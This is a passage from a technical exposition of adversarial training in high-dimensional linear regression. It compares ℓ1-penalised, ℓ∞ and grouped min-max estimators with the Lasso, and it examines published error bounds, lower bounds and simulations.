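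With 20 training images, the robust error rose with the training radius under both the lighting and motion blur attacks. Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with larger samples, above about 200 images for the lighting attack, while 50 were enough for motion blur. Under the lighting attack with 20 images, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training, even with early stopping for both methods. The pattern also appeared with two other network architectures.

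A similar reversal occurred on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, when the adversary could black out a 2 × 2 square. With 500 images, searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training increased the robust error, contrary to the usual advice that stronger training attacks give better protection. These experiments support the mechanism, but their samples are small, and the crossover depends on the attack and the data.

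### Cases where min-max training helps with few samples

On the same Waterbirds images, Clarysse and colleagues also trained and tested against ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which can change any pixel. Adversarial training lowered the robust error even with small samples, although it raised the standard error. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 per pixel value, the model from standard training misclassified every test image, so almost any protection was an improvement.

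The more familiar drawback of adversarial training is lower standard accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% but raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8%.

Min-max training also performs well in some theoretical settings. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that, for data from a mixture of two classes and moderate ℓp attacks, adversarially trained linear classifiers can achieve near-optimal standard and adversarial risks despite overfitting noisy training data. Learning to separate two class means is far easier than estimating the d unrelated coefficients of an isotropic regression.

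In regression, Ribeiro and Schön trained several estimators on 100 samples from their hidden-variable model, again with the features scaled to constant length. The ℓ1 norm of the ridge estimate kept growing with d at every penalty they tried, and ℓ2 adversarial training at small radii gave similar curves. ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso both stopped this growth, so their adversarial risk under ℓ∞ attacks did not increase indefinitely with d. Here ℓ∞ adversarial training beat ridge regression but not the Lasso.

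Whether min-max training helps or harms robustness depends on which weights the attack penalises. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack penalises weight on every feature, including the many that only fit noise. An attack confined to the signal penalises only the weight that the model needs. With few samples, the model can then fit the data with noise features instead, without increasing its training loss. Clarysse and colleagues suggest avoiding training attacks that heavily reduce class information when data are scarce, even if such attacks are expected at test time, but they present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

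## How much does sparsity help when it is imposed by a penalty?

An ℓ2 attack penalises only the length of θ. For a given length, the penalty is the same whether the weight is spread over ten features or 10,000, so it does not push min-max training towards sparse solutions. If θ0 is sparse, with only s nonzero coefficients, adding an ℓ1 penalty can do this. The benefit is limited by how accurately any method could estimate the robust optimum from n samples.

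### What no method can beat

Xing, Zhang and Cheng derive minimax lower bounds for this problem. Such a bound says that for every estimator there is some case in a given class where its expected squared error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at least a certain size. The class here contains all problems in which ‖θ0‖ is at most R, the noise is at most comparable to the signal, and the eigenvalues of Σ lie between two positive constants. The attack radius is also part of the worst case, since at a very large radius θ* is zero and estimating it takes no data. Up to constant factors, the bounds are

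without structure: the larger of dσ²/n and dR²/n

with sparsity: the larger of sσ²(1 + log(d/s))/n and R²n^(−2α/(2α+1))

The factor s(1 + log(d/s)) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose s features out of d, one of which has to be identified from the data. With d = 10,000 and s = 10, there are about 3 × 10³³ ways. The logarithm of that number is 77, and the formula gives 79.

The sparse bound assumes that the features have an order, such as positions along a chromosome, and that the absolute covariances in Σ between any feature and all those more than k positions away add up to at most a constant times k^(−α). A larger α means faster decay. At n = 200, the factor n^(−2α/(2α+1)) is 0.22 for α = 0.2 and 0.03 for α = 1.

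When n = 200, d = 10,000 and s = 10, the ratio s log d/n is about 0.46 (0.40 with the exact factor 1 + log(d/s)), while d/n is 50. The value 50 is only an illustration, because the bound without structure assumes that d is well below n. The bound can't hold literally here, since an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of at most R², not 50R². The argument about flat directions is more informative for such a large d. If Σ = I and θ0 points in a random direction, 200 samples give no information about 98% of its squared length.

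The 0.46 multiplies σ², so its size relative to the signal depends on ‖θ0‖². If the ten coefficients are all 1 and σ = 1, 0.46σ² is under 5% of ‖θ0‖² = 10. In the running example, where ‖θ0‖ = 1, it is almost half of ‖θ0‖².

### Why the bound stays positive without label noise

In ordinary regression without noise, d samples determine θ0 exactly, so the lower bound for estimating θ0 is zero. The bounds for θ* still have R² terms because θ* = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ0 also depends on Σ, which the labels don't determine.

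For example, suppose there is one feature, no noise, and ε = 1, so a single sample gives θ0. The robust optimum is 0.5θ0 if the feature has variance 1 and 0.62θ0 if it has variance 1.1. An estimate of the variance from 200 samples has a standard error of about 0.1, so 200 samples are too few to reliably distinguish the two cases.

This difficulty disappears for weak attacks. Without noise, the robust optimum equals θ0 up to the radius c0‖θ0‖/√(θ0ᵀΣ⁻¹θ0), which is 0.80 when Σ = I. Xing, Zhang and Cheng's claim that the lower bound is nonzero for any positive radius is false below this threshold when n is at least d, and their proof uses radii above it.

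The R² term of the sparse bound also looks less secure than the rest. The proof takes θ0 = (1, 0, …, 0) and compares Σ = I with a second covariance matrix too similar to be distinguished from it using n samples. The printed calculation of how far the robust optimum moves contains a factor that this θ0 does not produce. Without that factor, the squared distance is of order 1/n. This still gives a positive bound without noise, but proving the larger rate n^(−2α/(2α+1)) would require a different argument. The first term, sσ²(1 + log(d/s))/n, comes from an established result for ordinary sparse regression and is unaffected.

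Xing, Zhang and Cheng state the bounds for error against xᵀθ0 and note that the rates are the same for error against y. They also construct a two-stage estimator that matches the bounds. The more direct remedy is to keep min-max training and change its objective.

### Adding an ℓ1 penalty

Xing, Song and Cheng keep the ℓ2 attack and minimise

empirical adversarial risk + μ‖θ‖₁

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. With ε = 0 this is the Lasso.

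To see how the penalty selects features, take Σ = I and a parameter that uses only relevant features. Giving a little weight to an irrelevant feature changes the empirical adversarial risk only through chance correlations in the sample. The slope of the risk in that weight is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation

2√(empirical adversarial risk/n)

The penalty adds a slope of μ in both directions away from zero. If μ exceeds the absolute value of a feature's chance slope, the best weight for that feature is exactly zero. Among d irrelevant features, the largest chance slope is about √(2 log d) standard deviations, so μ has to be of order √(log d/n) to set all their weights to zero.

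The table shows the effect for n = 2,000 and d = 10,000, with ten coefficients equal to 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The values are approximate and come from the population formula and the slope calculation. Without a penalty, training usually returns the minimum-norm interpolator, because the threshold radius is about 0.55.

| Parameter | ℓ1 norm | Empirical adversarial risk | Population adversarial risk |
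|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max training, no penalty | 110 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Min-max training, μ = 0.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Robust optimum, 0.81 θ0 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

At μ = 0.5, all 9,990 irrelevant features get zero weight with a probability of about 95%. The estimate is close to 0.58 θ0, which is somewhat too short because the penalty also shrinks the relevant weights. Its population risk is still less than half that of unpenalised training, and the gap between its empirical and population risks has almost closed.

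With n = 200, the same approach fails in this example. The chance slopes have a standard deviation of at least 0.33, and the largest is about 1.3. But a penalty of 1.16 already sets the whole parameter to zero, so no value of μ keeps the relevant features and excludes all the others. A smaller penalty that admits some irrelevant features may still improve on no penalty, but s log d/n = 0.46 is evidently too large for the penalty to select only the relevant features under this attack.

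### The consistency theorem

Theorem 9 of Xing, Song and Cheng turns this into a general statement, with the following conditions:

- The data follow the Gaussian linear model with Σ = I, and θ0 is sparse. The robust optimum θ* then has the same s nonzero coefficients.
- The penalty satisfies μ/v → 0, but μ/v is at least c√(s log d/n) for some large constant c.
- The attack radius is below ‖θ0‖/(c0v), the cut-off from which the robust optimum is zero.
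- If training uses the smoothed attack, its parameter ξ satisfies ξ/v² → 0, and μ is much larger than ξ/v.

With probability tending to 1, the smoothed population risk of the trained parameter θ̂ then comes arbitrarily close to the minimal adversarial risk, relative to v². The theorem also bounds ‖θ̂ − θ*‖₁ by a constant times μ.

The two requirements on μ are compatible only if s log d/n → 0. That allows d to be far larger than n, where unpenalised training does no better than predicting zero. But the theorem doesn't specify c, and the convergence can be slow. For d = 10,000 and s = 10, bringing √(s log d/n) down to 0.1 takes about 9,200 samples, nearly as many as there are features.

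### How the proof works

Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error and S for the set of s features that θ* uses. The first step compares the penalised objective at θ̂ and θ*. Since θ̂ minimises it,

empirical risk at θ̂ − empirical risk at θ* ≤ μ(‖Δ on S‖₁ − ‖Δ outside S‖₁)

The sign of the last term is negative because θ* has no weight outside S, so any weight there adds to the penalty.

The second step uses convexity. The left-hand side is at least gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient of the empirical risk at θ*. The population gradient is zero at θ*, so the entries of g are chance fluctuations like the slopes above. If μ is at least twice the largest of them, combining the two inequalities gives

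‖Δ outside S‖₁ ≤ 3‖Δ on S‖₁

The error therefore can't spread thinly over thousands of irrelevant features. This step needs a gradient at θ*, and the upper limit on ε ensures that θ* is not zero, where there is a kink.

The third step assumes curvature, meaning that the empirical risk rises above its linear approximation at θ* by at least b‖Δ‖² for some b > 0. The first two steps limit this rise to 1.5μ‖Δ on S‖₁, which is at most 1.5μ√s‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ is at most 1.5μ√s/b.

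For least squares with n < d, no such b works for every Δ, because the risk doesn't change along the flat directions. But the proof needs curvature only for vectors that satisfy the inequality from the second step. Without an attack, this requirement is the restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires the average of (xᵀΔ)² over the sample to be at least b‖Δ‖² for every vector whose weight lies mostly on a few coordinates. Random data can meet this condition with n far below d. As in the uniform convergence argument, the average differs from ‖Δ‖² by at most order ‖Δ‖₁²√(log d/n), and ‖Δ‖₁ is at most 4√s‖Δ‖ for these vectors.

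### Why the curvature needs a second check

For least squares, checking XᵀX/n once is enough, because the Hessian is the same at every θ. The adversarial risk also contains the cross term 2ε‖θ‖ · mean|r|, whose curvature changes with θ and can be negative. If a step makes θ longer and the residuals smaller, the cross term curves downwards. Steps towards an overfitted parameter typically do both, so the cross term could cancel the curvature where the proof relies on it.

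Xing, Song and Cheng show that some curvature survives. On average, the squared residuals contribute ‖Δ‖² and the term ε²‖θ‖² contributes ε²‖Δ‖². The cross term removes at most 2εc0‖Δ‖², and 2εc0 is never more than 1 + c0²ε². What remains is at least

(1 − c0²)ε²‖Δ‖² ≈ 0.36ε²‖Δ‖²

The differences between sample and population averages are small for the restricted set of vectors.

This lower bound vanishes as ε goes to zero, even though the Lasso works without any attack. This happens because the last inequality in the proof is loose for small ε. The remaining curvature is at least (1 − 2εc0 + ε²)‖Δ‖², and the factor in brackets never falls below 1 − c0² ≈ 0.36. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 0.85, while the proof uses 0.0036. A weak attack therefore doesn't make the penalised problem harder than ordinary sparse regression.

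The proof is limited in two other ways. Its last inequality implies that ‖Δ‖₁ is at most of order sμ, not μ as in the theorem, so the stated rate holds only if the number of relevant features is bounded. When s grows, the bound on the average of (xᵀΔ)² is also too weak unless s² log d/n → 0. However, the required penalty seems larger than necessary by a factor of √s, because the largest entry of g is only of order v√(log d/n). With a penalty of that order and a sharper restricted eigenvalue bound for Gaussian data, the same three steps give a squared error of order sv² log d/n. This is close to the first term of the sparse lower bound when signal and noise are comparable.

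### When the robust optimum is not sparse

The theorem relies on θ* being sparse, which does not follow from the sparsity of θ0 alone. Multiplying out the formula for θ* gives λθ* = Σ(θ0 − θ*). For a single feature j, this means

weight of feature j in θ* = Cov(xⱼ, xᵀ(θ0 − θ*))/λ

The robust optimum θ* does not fit the part of the signal xᵀ(θ0 − θ*), because doing so would make θ longer. Any feature correlated with this part receives some weight, even if its coefficient in θ0 is zero.

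θ* is sparse if the relevant features are uncorrelated with all the irrelevant ones. Xing, Song and Cheng give this example after their Proposition 8, which shows that the sparsity of θ* depends on Σ. Xing, Zhang and Cheng make the broader claim that θ* does not inherit the sparsity of θ0, which is true in general but not in this case.

The robust optimum can be dense even when θ0 is sparse, as an example with two features shows. Let both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and let θ0 = (1, 0), σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Then λ is about 0.98, and the robust optimum is about (0.47, 0.13). The second feature has no effect on the label, but it is correlated with the first, so dividing the weight between them gives nearly the same predictions with a smaller Euclidean norm. Requiring sparsity raises the population adversarial risk only slightly here, from 1.72 at the robust optimum to 1.76 at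 the best parameter that uses only the first feature.

Sparsity can do much more harm when there are many partial copies of the relevant feature. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant features each equal half the relevant feature plus independent noise of variance 0.75. A parameter that ignores the relevant feature and puts a weight of 0.002 on each of the others predicts almost as well as θ0, because the independent noise averages out. Its length is 0.06, and its population adversarial risk is about 1.05, close to the noise variance of 1. The best parameter that uses only the relevant feature has a risk of 1.76. An ℓ1 penalty favours this worse parameter because its ℓ1 norm is 0.52, compared with 2 for the other.

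This covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of about 250, so it doesn't fit the assumption in both papers that the eigenvalues are bounded. But strongly correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels in an image, are common in practice. Under an ℓ2 attack, they can make it more robust to spread the weight across features, even when the true model is sparse.

### Experiments with neural networks

In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng also published experiments with the penalty on image classifiers. The first experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. They trained it under an ℓ2 attack of radius 3, using a small random selection of images to imitate the high-dimensional case, and repeated the experiment 30 times. A penalty of 0.001 clearly raised accuracy on attacked test images. Accuracy on unaltered images approached 99% quickly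 as the sample grew, with or without the penalty. The penalty gave a similar improvement under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.3.

Both versions of the network classified every training image correctly, attacked or not. In the linear theory, the penalty works by preventing an exact fit to noisy labels. Perfect training accuracy is weaker than an exact fit, but the result suggests that the penalty can help by changing which of the models that separate the training data is learned, an effect the theorem doesn't cover.

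The second experiment used all the CIFAR-10 training images and a much larger network, WideResNet34-10, with a penalty of 0.00001. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Penalty | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | none | 84.35 | 61.76 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ1 | 86.57 | 63.07 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | none | 82.87 | 50.34 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | ℓ1 | 84.80 | 54.26 |

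The reported standard deviations are below 0.4 percentage points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The larger gain under attack, 3.9 points, occurred with the ℓ∞ attack, although such an attack already acts as an ℓ1 penalty in a linear model.

These results are weaker evidence for sparsity than for penalties in general. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, far more samples than input features, and Xing, Song and Cheng note that their theorem does not address this case. They chose the ℓ1 penalty so that its size was comparable to the loss. They compared training with this penalty only to training without it, so a penalty that shrinks all the weights without setting any to zero might have produced the same improvement.

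## Can the shape of the attack supply the sparsity or the grouping?

An ℓ∞ attack puts an ℓ1 penalty into the min-max objective without anyone having to add one. For a linear model, the empirical adversarial risk under such an attack is

mean r² + (2ε · mean|r|) · ‖θ‖₁ + ε²‖θ‖₁²

The Lasso minimises mean r² + μ‖θ‖₁ with a fixed weight μ. Under the attack, the weight on ‖θ‖₁ is 2ε · mean|r|, so it depends on how well θ fits the training data. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the weight is about 0.16 at the true parameter θ0, but at most 0.002 at a parameter that fits every label to within 0.01.

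On some data the penalty weight hardly changes, and the two methods give nearly the same estimates. Ribeiro and colleagues compared them on a data set with ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. When they plotted the estimated coefficients against the ℓ1 norm of the estimate, the curves for the Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable. In this data set, all the labels are positive and every feature averages zero over the sample. So as long as each prediction stays below its label, all the residuals are positive and mean|r| equals the average label, whatever θ is. The penalty weight is then constant, as in the Lasso.

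The square-root Lasso is an even closer relative. It minimises √(mean r²) + λ‖θ‖₁. Squaring this objective doesn't change its minimiser and gives

mean r² + (2λ · √(mean r²)) · ‖θ‖₁ + λ²‖θ‖₁²

The only difference from the min-max objective is that the root mean square residual replaces the mean absolute residual. For Gaussian residuals, the mean absolute residual is c0 ≈ 0.80 times the root mean square.

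Both methods also guard against changes to the data matrix X. Adversarial training limits the change to each row, which holds one sample's features. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier result that the square-root Lasso instead limits the ℓ2 length of the change to each column, which holds one feature's values across all samples. Under the column limit, an adversary could apply all of the allowed change in a feature to a single sample.

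### A radius that does not depend on the noise

Let e be the vector of the n noise terms in the labels. The largest slope due to noise at θ0 is 2‖Xᵀe‖∞/n, and the Lasso's weight μ has to exceed it. The right μ is therefore proportional to σ, which is rarely known.

The weight that the attack produces at θ0 is 2ε‖e‖₁/n, which is also proportional to σ. It exceeds the largest chance slope if

ε > ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁

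Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio doesn't depend on σ. For Gaussian noise, it is about √(2 log d/n)/c0. The scale of the features still matters because ε is measured in their units.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for any radius above three times this ratio:

(1/n)‖X(θ̂ − θ0)‖₂² ≤ 8ε‖θ0‖₁ · (‖e‖₁/n + 10ε‖θ0‖₁)

The left-hand side is the in-sample prediction error, the average squared difference between the predictions of θ̂ and θ0 on the unaltered training inputs. With ε of order √(log d/n), the bound falls like 1/√n. It holds without a sparse θ0 or any condition on correlations between features. The corresponding Lasso bound, 8μ‖θ0‖₁, falls at the same rate but requires a μ that depends on σ.

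We cannot compute the ratio exactly because e is unknown, but we can simulate it. On the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues drew a random Gaussian vector ξ and used a radius proportional to ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁. Min-max training at this radius predicted about as well as a Lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation.

### Interpolation at small radii

Unlike the Lasso's fixed penalty weight, a weight that adapts to the noise can also fall to zero, as it does at an interpolator. This is why min-max training still fits the noise exactly at radii below the interpolation threshold.

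Ribeiro and colleagues show by contradiction that, for large n, the radius required by the error bound is above this threshold. If the bound applied to an interpolator, its in-sample error would have to approach zero, but that error is the average squared noise, about σ². A direct calculation gives a rough estimate of the gap when log d is small compared with n and ‖θ0‖₁ is small compared with σ√(n/log d). The threshold is then at most about c0√(2 log d/n), which is less than two thirds of the ratio ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁.

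The square-root Lasso has the same weakness. Its loss, √(mean r²), has a kink where all the residuals are zero, and for λ below some positive threshold its minimiser has zero residuals. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) proves a matching result for an adversarial version of principal component analysis. One step of its algorithm consists of adversarial regressions, and each returns the smallest-ℓ1 interpolator exactly when the radius is below a threshold.

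### A faster rate for sparse parameters

Xie and Huo, in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024), improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n when θ0 is sparse. They take X as fixed, with more features than samples and columns of length at most √n, and assume Gaussian noise. The matrix must satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition with some constant b > 0. Their Theorem 2.3 states that if θ0 has s nonzero coefficients and

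ε ≥ 2‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁

then

(1/2n)‖X(θ̂ − θ0)‖₂² ≤ 3ε²s · max{ (9/b)(‖e‖₁/n)², 164‖θ0‖₂² }

A radius of about 5.5√(log d/n) satisfies the condition with high probability (the proof gives 5.7 rather than 5.5). The bound is then of order s log d/n if σ and ‖θ0‖₂ stay bounded. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor for all s-sparse parameters.

The proof starts by limiting the size of θ̂. Xie and Huo multiply the optimality condition of the min-max problem by Δ = θ̂ − θ0. The result is a quadratic inequality in a, the square root of the in-sample prediction error. If ‖θ̂‖₁ were larger than 9‖θ0‖₁, no value of a would satisfy this inequality. Hence

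‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ 9‖θ0‖₁

Next, they compare the objective at θ̂ and at θ0. The average absolute residual at θ̂ is at least ‖e‖₁/n − a, and the condition on ε controls the correlation between the noise and the features. Together these give

a²/2 ≤ (ε/2)(‖e‖₁/n)(‖Δ‖₁ + 2‖θ0‖₁ − 2‖θ̂‖₁) + εa‖θ̂‖₁ + (ε²/2)(‖θ0‖₁² − ‖θ̂‖₁²)

Suppose first that the bracket with the three ℓ1 norms is negative or zero. Then ‖θ̂‖₁ is at least ‖θ0‖₁, so only the middle term on the right can be positive. This gives a ≤ 2ε‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ 18ε‖θ0‖₁.

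If the bracket is positive, at most three quarters of the ℓ1 norm of Δ lies outside the s relevant features. The restricted eigenvalue condition then bounds the part of ‖Δ‖₁ on the relevant features by a√(s/b), and solving for a gives the theorem. In both cases a² is at most of order ε²s, because ‖θ0‖₁² ≤ s‖θ0‖₂².

The middle term εa‖θ̂‖₁ does not appear in the corresponding argument for the Lasso. It appears here because the penalty weight may drop as θ̂ fits the noise, and the proof allows for the largest possible drop. That allowance also produces the term 164‖θ0‖₂² in the theorem. The best possible rate is proportional to σ², but this bound stays the same when the noise becomes very small, so it matches that rate only when signal and noise are comparable.

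The dependence on ‖θ0‖₂ may be an artefact of the proof. For Σ = I, a short calculation with the population formula shows that the robust optimum θ* under an ℓ∞ attack satisfies

‖θ* − θ0‖₂ ≤ (ε√s/c0) · √(standard risk of θ*)

When ε√s is well below c0, the distance is therefore at most of order ε√s · σ, however large θ0 is. This bound covers only the error the attack would cause with unlimited data, not the sampling error.

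### The size of the constants

One of the models that Xie and Huo simulate shows how loose the bound is. It has 500 features, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and eight nonzero coefficients (0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.25, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1.05), so ‖θ0‖₂² = 3.95 and ‖θ0‖₁ = 4.6. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, a model that always predicts zero has an in-sample error of about 3.95. The bound drops below 3.95 only with more than a million samples.

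In this model, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound has the slower rate but is smaller at any realistic sample size. Its second term, 80ε²‖θ0‖₁², also falls like 1/n, with a much smaller constant. At equal radii, their bound is lower than Xie and Huo's for every ε above about 0.0001. Xie and Huo contribute a faster rate but not a usable error estimate.

### Large samples with few features

How the radius should shrink is clearer when the number of features is fixed and only the sample grows. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, derive the limiting distribution of θ̂ for this case. The result depends on how quickly ε goes to zero:

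- If ε falls faster than 1/√n, θ̂ has the same limiting distribution as least squares, so the attack makes no difference in the limit.
- If ε is a constant divided by √n, the error multiplied by √n converges to a random vector. Its entries for the irrelevant features are all exactly zero with positive probability.
- If ε falls more slowly than 1/√n, the error is of the same order as ε and, divided by ε, converges to a fixed vector.

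For ℓp attacks with p strictly between 1 and infinity, the dual norm has no kink at zero weights, and the limiting distribution never puts positive probability on exact zeros.

Xie and Huo conclude that only a radius of order 1/√n can recover sparsity, and that however fast the radius shrinks, min-max training selects the wrong set of features with a probability that does not vanish. Both claims seem too strong for uncorrelated features. If ε = n^(−1/3), the penalty weight is of order n^(−1/3), while the slopes that irrelevant features show by chance are of order n^(−1/2). The penalty therefore sets all irrelevant weights to zero with probability tending to 1 as n grows, and the relevant weights stay nonzero because their bias vanishes. The disadvantage of this radius is that the bias is much larger than the sampling error.

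In their simulation with ten features, three of them relevant, the distance between θ̂ and θ0 at n = 1,000 was 0.242 for ε = n^(−1/3), 0.050 for ε = n^(−1/2) and 0.030 for ε = 1/n. The weakest attack gave the most accurate estimate of the three at every sample size from 100 to 1,000. Getting exact zeros therefore requires a different radius from getting accurate coefficients.

A two-step method reconciles the two aims by changing the shape of the attack. It first computes the least-squares estimate, then lets the adversary shift feature j by up to ε divided by the absolute value of the j-th estimated coefficient. Features with small estimated coefficients therefore receive a large attack, and training drops them. For radii between 1/n and 1/√n, Xie and Huo prove that this adaptive method selects exactly the right features with probability tending to 1 and has no asymptotic bias. With isotropic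 features, its total asymptotic variance is σ²s, compared with σ²d for least squares. In the simulation, its error at n = 1,000 was 0.025.

Least squares has a unique solution only if d is at most n, so this version doesn't extend directly to the high-dimensional case. Its attack is also a statistical device, since a real adversary has no reason to concentrate on the features with the smallest least-squares coefficients.

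### Attacks on groups of features

Features often come in groups, such as the genes of one biological pathway or the indicator variables that encode one categorical factor. In their paper on high-dimensional rates, Xie and Huo divide the d features into L non-overlapping groups. Their (2,∞) attack can shift all groups at once, moving the features of group l by any vector of ℓ2 length up to ε/ω_l. The positive numbers ω_l set the groups' relative budgets.

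Writing θ_l for the weights in group l, the dual norm is

‖θ₁‖₂/ω₁ + ‖θ₂‖₂/ω₂ + … + ‖θ_L‖₂/ω_L

With all ω_l = 1, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm if every group has a single feature and the ℓ2 norm if one group contains all the features, so the attack ranges from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. The dual norm has a kink wherever all the weights of a group are zero, so training can drop whole groups, but it doesn't tend to set individual weights to zero within the groups it keeps.

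The theorem and its proof closely follow the ungrouped case. The condition on the radius is now

2‖(Xᵀe)_l‖₂/‖e‖₁ ≤ ε/ω_l for every group l

where (Xᵀe)_l contains the entries of Xᵀe that belong to group l. The restricted eigenvalue condition applies to vectors whose weight lies mostly in a few groups. Xie and Huo also assume that the features within each group are uncorrelated in the sample and have variance 1. For a group of d_l features, a budget ε/ω_l of about 2.7√((3d_l + 9 log L)/n) then satisfies the condition with high probability.

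Suppose that the nonzero coefficients lie in g active groups, which together contain |G| coefficients. The prediction error is then of order

(|G| + g log L)/n

The ungrouped rate s log d/n includes a factor of log d for every nonzero coefficient, because training has to find each one separately. With groups, the logarithm applies only once per active group, but training also has to estimate the zero coefficients in those groups.

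### A worked comparison

In the simulated model with 500 features, Xie and Huo use 125 groups of four. The eight nonzero coefficients fill two groups exactly, so |G| = 8 and g = 2. The table compares this arrangement with a hypothetical one that puts each nonzero coefficient in a different group. The last column includes the printed constants, 432 for the grouped bound and 192 for the ungrouped one, on the assumption that the remaining factor is the same in both.

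| Position of the 8 nonzero coefficients | Ungrouped rate times n | Grouped rate times n | Grouped bound divided by ungrouped bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 groups | 49.7 | 17.7 | 0.80 |
| In 8 groups | 49.7 | 70.6 | 3.2 |

If the constants are ignored, grouping appears to reduce the error by a factor of 2.8 when the groups are right. With the printed constants, the factor is only 1.25. Part of this loss comes from the proof, which arrives at 144|G| + 432g log L and then rounds the first constant up to 432. Without this step, the factor would be about 1.8. When the nonzero coefficients are scattered, grouping gives the larger bound with or without the constants. Both bounds are upper limits, so their ratio doesn't show how much the actual errors differ.

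Xie and Huo simulated both methods for sample sizes from 50 to 400, with five random samples at each size. On a log-log plot of prediction error against sample size, the slope was about −1 for both methods, in line with the 1/n rate, and the error was lower for the grouped attack. At the largest sample size, the estimates of the eight coefficients were too small by about 0.03 on average under the ℓ∞ attack and by about 0.02 under the grouped attack. A second model, with 600 features in groups of three and six nonzero coefficients in two groups, gave similar results.

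These simulations don't isolate the benefit of grouping. Both attacks had a radius of 1/√n, but the ℓ∞ attack applied that limit to the change in each feature, while the grouped attack applied it to the ℓ2 length of the change to each group. The grouped attack is therefore weaker. The dual norm of the true parameter θ0 is 2.3 for the grouped attack and 4.6 for the ℓ∞ attack, so the grouped attack penalises θ0 half as much. One would expect less shrinkage even if the grouping carried no information. A fair comparison would tune both radii.

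The radius in the simulations was also much smaller than the theorem requires. If the features have variance 1, the ratio condition requires a radius of about 8/√n, and the formula with the constant 5.5 gives 13.6/√n, which is 0.68 at n = 400. For uncorrelated features, the robust optimum under an ℓ∞ attack is zero once ε reaches the largest coefficient divided by c0v, which is 0.66 here. At the theorem's radius, min-max training would have returned zero or something close to it at every sample size in the simulation. So the observed slopes are evidence for the 1/n rate at a smaller radius, which the theorem does not cover.

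### Small clean error does not imply robustness

All these theorems bound the error on unaltered training inputs. A small error means θ̂ predicts nearly as θ0 does on those inputs, but θ0 itself may be a poor choice under attack. The next table shows this for the simulated model with 500 features, assuming Σ = I. The middle row gives the parameter that minimises the population adversarial risk at ε = 0.5. It reduces each of the four large coefficients by about 0.59 and sets the other four to zero.

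| Parameter | Clean error ‖θ − θ0‖₂² | Population adversarial risk, ε = 0.05 | Population adversarial risk, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 | 0 | 0.10 | 5.67 |
| Robust optimum for ε = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3.65 |
| 0 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A method that recovers θ0 is nearly as robust as possible at ε = 0.05, the simulated radius for n = 400, but at ε = 0.5 its model does worse than predicting zero.

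The theorems apply to the favourable case because their attack radius shrinks as n grows. An attack of radius ε raises the square root of the population risk by at most ε‖θ̂‖₁, by Ribeiro and Schön's inequality. The first step of Xie and Huo's proof limits this increase to 9ε‖θ0‖₁. At their radius, this bound goes to zero if ‖θ0‖₁ is bounded and log d/n → 0, so the adversary they train against is harmless in the limit.

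For a fixed radius, Theorem 2.3 remains true but gives no useful guarantee, because its right-hand side is at least 492ε²s‖θ0‖₂² however many samples there are. The proof is not the only reason for this. When the radius is fixed, θ̂ should approach θ* rather than θ0, so its distance from θ0 should not go to zero.

### Consequences for the gap

The bound ‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ 9‖θ0‖₁ is more useful for robustness than the theorem it helps to prove. It needs only a lower limit on the radius, so it also holds at fixed radii. In the gap between the two adversarial risks, the attack multiplies the difference E|r| − mean|r| by 2ε‖θ̂‖₁. The bound keeps this factor at or below 18ε‖θ0‖₁, so at the theorem's radius the attack amplifies the ordinary gap less as n grows.

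The other part of the gap, E r² − mean r², has no such factor, so one has to bound it over all parameters that training might return. The general limit ‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ v/ε is too weak at a radius of order √(log d/n), because it then grows like √(n/log d) and cancels the benefit of more data. The limit 9‖θ0‖₁ doesn't grow with n, so the uniform bound over ℓ1 balls makes both parts of the gap small if the training features are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with variances of at most 1. Their total is of order ‖θ0‖₁²√(log d/n) when signal and noise are comparable. If ‖θ0‖₂ is bounded, an n much larger than s² log d is enough to make this total small.

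This argument adds an assumption that Xie and Huo don't make, since their X is fixed. With a fixed X, we can infer little about the error on new inputs from a small in-sample error. In the first case of the proof, Δ may have most of its weight outside the relevant features, and the restricted eigenvalue condition then gives no bound on ‖Δ‖₂. Xie and Huo name the estimation error as a topic for future work.

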